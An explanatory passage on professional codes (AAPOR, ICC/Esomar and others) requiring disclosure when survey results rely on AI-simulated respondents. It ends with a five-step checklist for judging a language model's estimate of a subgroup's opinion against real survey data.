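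AAPOR's members wrote many of the task force's proposals into their rules in June. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) says that simulated respondents are not "participants" and that researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. This rule applies however accurate the simulation is. By contrast, Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance from a trade body for market researchers, says that nobody should present synthetic data as equivalent to human responses "without appropriate validation", so good enough evidence might justify doing so.

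When researchers publish results that involve simulated answers, AAPOR requires them to disclose:

- how they generated the answers
- how many human responses they collected
- what they used AI to do
- whether and how people checked its output

The task force advises against reporting the number of simulated respondents because people can learn little about data quality from that number. A claim such as "based on 10,000 AI voters" is therefore not a reason to trust an estimate.

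The code requires researchers to disclose the total number of human responses immediately, but the number behind each subgroup figure only within 30 days of a request. An official could therefore receive a report that follows the code and not know that its figure for older Hispanic women comes from six people.

The international code from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and Esomar, a global association of researchers, also requires disclosure (ICC/Esomar, 2025). Researchers must explain the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and tell the public if they used synthetic data, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*. ICC's *Marketing and advertising* page lists clients among those the code covers, so it should apply to an agency that hires a research firm. But these are professional rules, not laws, and if a civil servant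 asks a chatbot what older renters think, there may be no researcher to disclose anything.

### Checks before relying on a group figure

If the agency receives a report that 44% of older renters support the flood charge, an official should ask for five things before using that figure.

1. **Answers from real members of the group.** Separate figures for renters and for older people are not enough to show that the model is right about older renters. Suppose the agency finds a recent random survey that asked the same question, and 54% of its older renters supported the charge.

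2. **The number of people behind the figure.** If the survey included 120 older renters, it can provide a rough estimate. If it included 12, the official should combine it with information from larger groups, for example through MRP, or arrange more interviews.

3. **An error range.** With 120 people, the margin is about 9 points, so real support is probably between 45% and 63%. The survey cannot establish which side has a majority. With 400 people, the margin would be about 5 points. The model's figure needs a range too, and it should come from the model's past errors for this group. If those errors were typically about 10 points, a rough range would be 24% to 64%.

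4. **A simple baseline.** The official should compare the model's past estimates for the group with the national average, or with an estimate that adds the separate effects of renting and age. If the simpler method has been more accurate, the model has not earned a place in the decision.

5. **A label that states who answered.** "44% of older renters support the charge" is misleading if no renter answered the question. A better label would be "A language model's estimate; no older renters interviewed". The survey result should carry its own label, "54% of 120 older renters interviewed in May", and the two labels should stay with the figures in every later summary, including the one that reaches the person who makes the decision.
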